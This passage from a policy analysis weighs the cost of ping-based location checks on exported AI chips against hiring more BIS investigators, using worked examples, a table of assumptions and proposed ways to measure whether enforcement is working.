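The number of landmark servers needed depends on the precision required. The later IAPS outline cites one experiment that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and another that achieved similar precision using 450 in the United States. Covering the world that precisely might take more than 500. Showing that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is not in China would take far fewer.

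| Item | Cost | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software system, according to IAPS | Under $1 million over several years | Probably chip makers |
| 100 to 500 landmarks, according to CSIS | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Probably chip makers |
| Ten BIS staff to run the Act, according to the Congressional Budget Office | $12 million through 2031 | Taxpayers |
| All of BIS in fiscal year 2025 | $191 million | Taxpayers |
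| All of BIS in fiscal year 2027, as requested | $450 million | Taxpayers |

Avellar and Grunewald cite the $450 million request, which is about twice BIS's 2026 budget, but say that even this wouldn't fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. At CSIS's highest price, the landmarks would cost less than 3 per cent of the $450 million.

The landmarks look more expensive when compared with investigators. The Congressional Budget Office's figures imply a cost of roughly $240,000 a year for each BIS employee. At that rate, $2.5 million would pay for ten people for a year, and $12.5 million would pay for about 50. BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators in early 2025. Christian Chung's proposed group of ten intelligence officers would cost about as much as 100 landmarks, not counting secure offices and computers.

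Congress can't simply trade checks on chips for intelligence about buyers, because the money for each comes from a different place. Under the Act, companies would bear most of the cost of the checks. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are. Rejecting the Act would save Nvidia money, but BIS wouldn't get any of it. The burden on BIS would be the staff time spent on failed checks, which the budget office's estimate leaves out.

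### CSET's simulation

CSET has published the most detailed comparison of costs so far, but it compares only two ways of locating chips. Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of ping-based checks and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings and a small number of inspections.

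Pings did well because each inspection needs another trip, while a landmark can check thousands of chips for little more than the cost of checking one. If a BIS officer costs $240,000 a year and makes 100 visits, each visit costs $2,400 before travel. Visiting 1,000 sites four times a year would cost $9.6 million. At CSIS's highest price, 500 landmarks would cost $12.5 million and could check the same sites every day, at about $34 a check.

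But a daily ping isn't 90 times as useful as a quarterly visit, because most replies only confirm the previous day's. On these rough figures, inspections could be about as cost-effective as pings if landmarks were as expensive as CSIS's upper estimate and inspectors were hard to fool. At IAPS's price, pings would be far more cost-effective. The strength of CSET's finding therefore depends on whether its scenarios included conditions that favoured inspections.

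The 10 million scenarios also show what follows from many combinations of assumptions, not what has been observed. Running more of them doesn't correct a mistake that they all share. Nobody has yet measured how often pings catch real smugglers who are trying to cheat.

CSET's simulation is a good reason to buy pings before a large programme of routine inspections, but not before hiring analysts or paying informants. The simulation did not compare either method with intelligence work. That comparison would be much harder to make, because an analyst might find nothing for a year and then expose a network that had moved 20,000 chips.

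### Thirty investigations: an illustration

An invented example shows how checks, tips and staff affect one another. Suppose 1,000 sites have received AI chips and 50 of them have diverted some. Suppose also that BIS has enough staff for 30 full investigations a year, and that a full investigation always shows whether a site has diverted chips.

If BIS chose sites at random for 30 investigations, 5 per cent would find a diverter on average, so it would catch 1.5. If it followed tips that were right 20 per cent of the time, it would catch 6.

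Now suppose a location check flags 80 per cent of the diverters and 5 per cent of the honest sites. It would flag 40 of the 50 diverters and about 48 of the 950 honest sites. Slightly less than half of the flags would be correct:

40 ÷ (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46 per cent

Investigating 30 of the flagged sites would catch about 14 diverters. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the results.

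| Assumptions | Random choice | Tips | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Tips are right half the time | 1.5 | 15 | 14 |
| The check flags 1% of honest sites | 1.5 | 6 | 24 |
| The check flags 20% of honest sites | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| The check flags only 40% of diverters | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| BIS can make 10 investigations | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| BIS can make 120 investigations | 6 | 24 | 40 |

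In the original example, following up flags works better than following up tips, unless more than about 17 per cent of honest sites fail the check. Reducing false alarms is therefore important. The IAPS outline proposes calibrating each landmark so that about 95 per cent of test measurements fall within its distance limit. Because one reading in 20 could then be wrong, it recommends comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip.

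If errors were independent, three wrong readings in a row would happen only once in 8,000 times, but an odd network route may distort every reading from the same building. Repeating the reading also doesn't help with chips that are switched off but haven't been diverted, so for those it would be better to ask the owner first, as the June version of the Act allows. If owners' explanations cleared four fifths of the false alarms and none of the real diverters, 30 investigations would catch about 24 diverters. Presumably, though, some diverters would lie well enough to be cleared.

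The row in which the check flags only 40 per cent of diverters roughly matches a case where half of the 50 violators leave their chips in place and rent them to restricted companies. The check would still be useful, but it would find almost none of those 25 sites.

BIS would do best by combining the two sources. Suppose it has 100 tips about different sites, of which 20 are right. The check would flag 16 of the 20 diverters and 4 of the 80 honest sites. BIS could investigate those 20 flagged sites first and catch 16 diverters, then use its last 10 investigations on other flagged sites and catch about 4 more. It would catch about 20 in total, compared with 14 using flags alone and 6 using tips alone. The gain would be smaller if smugglers who are good at fooling landmarks were also good at avoiding informants.

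### Where to spend the next dollar

If each investigator completes three investigations a year, BIS would need ten investigators for the original 30 investigations. Hiring ten more at $240,000 each would cost about as much as 100 landmarks at CSIS's price.

If BIS has only its tips to work from, ten more investigators would raise the number of diverters it catches from 6 to 12. Adding landmarks instead would raise it to 14, but the difference between 12 and 14 is too small to matter, given how rough the assumptions are. Paying for both would raise it to 27, because BIS would have better leads and more people to follow them.

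If tips were right 40 per cent of the time, BIS would already catch 12. Ten more investigators would raise that to 24, while landmarks would raise it only to 14 if BIS followed up only on the flags. An agency with good informants and a backlog of unopened cases should hire investigators first.

At $12.5 million, landmarks are also a worse purchase than more investigators. The same money would pay for about 50 of them, who could catch another 31 diverters if 20 per cent of their tips were right. But BIS would then need nearly 200 tips of that quality every year, and it can't get tips on demand, so adding investigators would eventually require a new source of leads.

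Once location checks are running, BIS should spend any extra money on staff to investigate flagged sites until it has investigated them all. Each of the 88 flagged sites has a 46 per cent chance of being a diverter. Only 10 diverters are among the more than 900 unflagged sites, so the chance of finding one by investigating an unflagged site is about 1 in 90. After investigating the flagged sites, BIS should spend on informants, company records and analysts, which might help it find the diverters that the check missed.

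Under the Act, BIS probably wouldn't have to choose between landmarks and investigators, because companies would pay for the landmarks. Congress could then get the same result as buying both by passing the Act and funding ten more investigators at the same time. If it passed the Act without funding the investigators, BIS would have 88 flags but only enough staff to follow up on 30 of them.

None of these purchases would help much if senior officials stopped cases from going forward, as former Commerce officials allege happened in 2025.

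### How to tell whether the mix is working

Arrests, fines and failed checks are the easiest things to count, but all three can rise either because enforcement has improved or because smuggling has increased. The share of estimated smuggling that has become public is also a poor measure of success. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents, almost half of its estimated total of 660,000, but it reached that total partly by assuming a detection rate, so the share mostly reflects its own assumptions.

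A better measure is the share of investigations that confirm diversion, counted separately for each kind of lead. BIS would record whether each case began with a tip, a licence application, secret intelligence, a failed check or random selection. If failed checks led to confirmed diversion 10 per cent of the time and tips 30 per cent, BIS should move staff towards tips and try to find out why so many failed checks were false alarms. It would also need to count how many honest companies it had investigated and how long their orders were delayed.

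Using two sources would also let BIS estimate how many diverters it had missed. Biologists do something similar when they count fish by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If tips and checks work independently, the estimate is:

total diverters ≈ (found by tips × found by checks) ÷ found by both

In the example, tips identify 20 diverters, checks identify 40, and 16 are on both lists. If BIS had confirmed them all, it would estimate the total as 20 × 40 ÷ 16 = 50, which is the true number. In reality, some diverters would be good at hiding from both tips and checks, which would make the estimate too low. But it would still be a better guide than a detection rate borrowed from tax evasion, and BIS can produce it only if it uses both approaches.

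BIS could measure detection more directly with test purchases. Its agents could pose as a front company, buy 50 batches of chips and move them to warehouses in permitted countries without telling the sellers. If the sellers' questions exposed 10 batches and location checks exposed another 25, BIS would know how often each method caught its own agents. Professional smugglers might be harder to catch. The purchases would tie up a lot of money, but BIS could sell the chips afterwards.

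BIS should also record the time between the delivery of a large order and the first serious question about it. Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware for about three years, so a serious question after three months could have stopped most of its orders.
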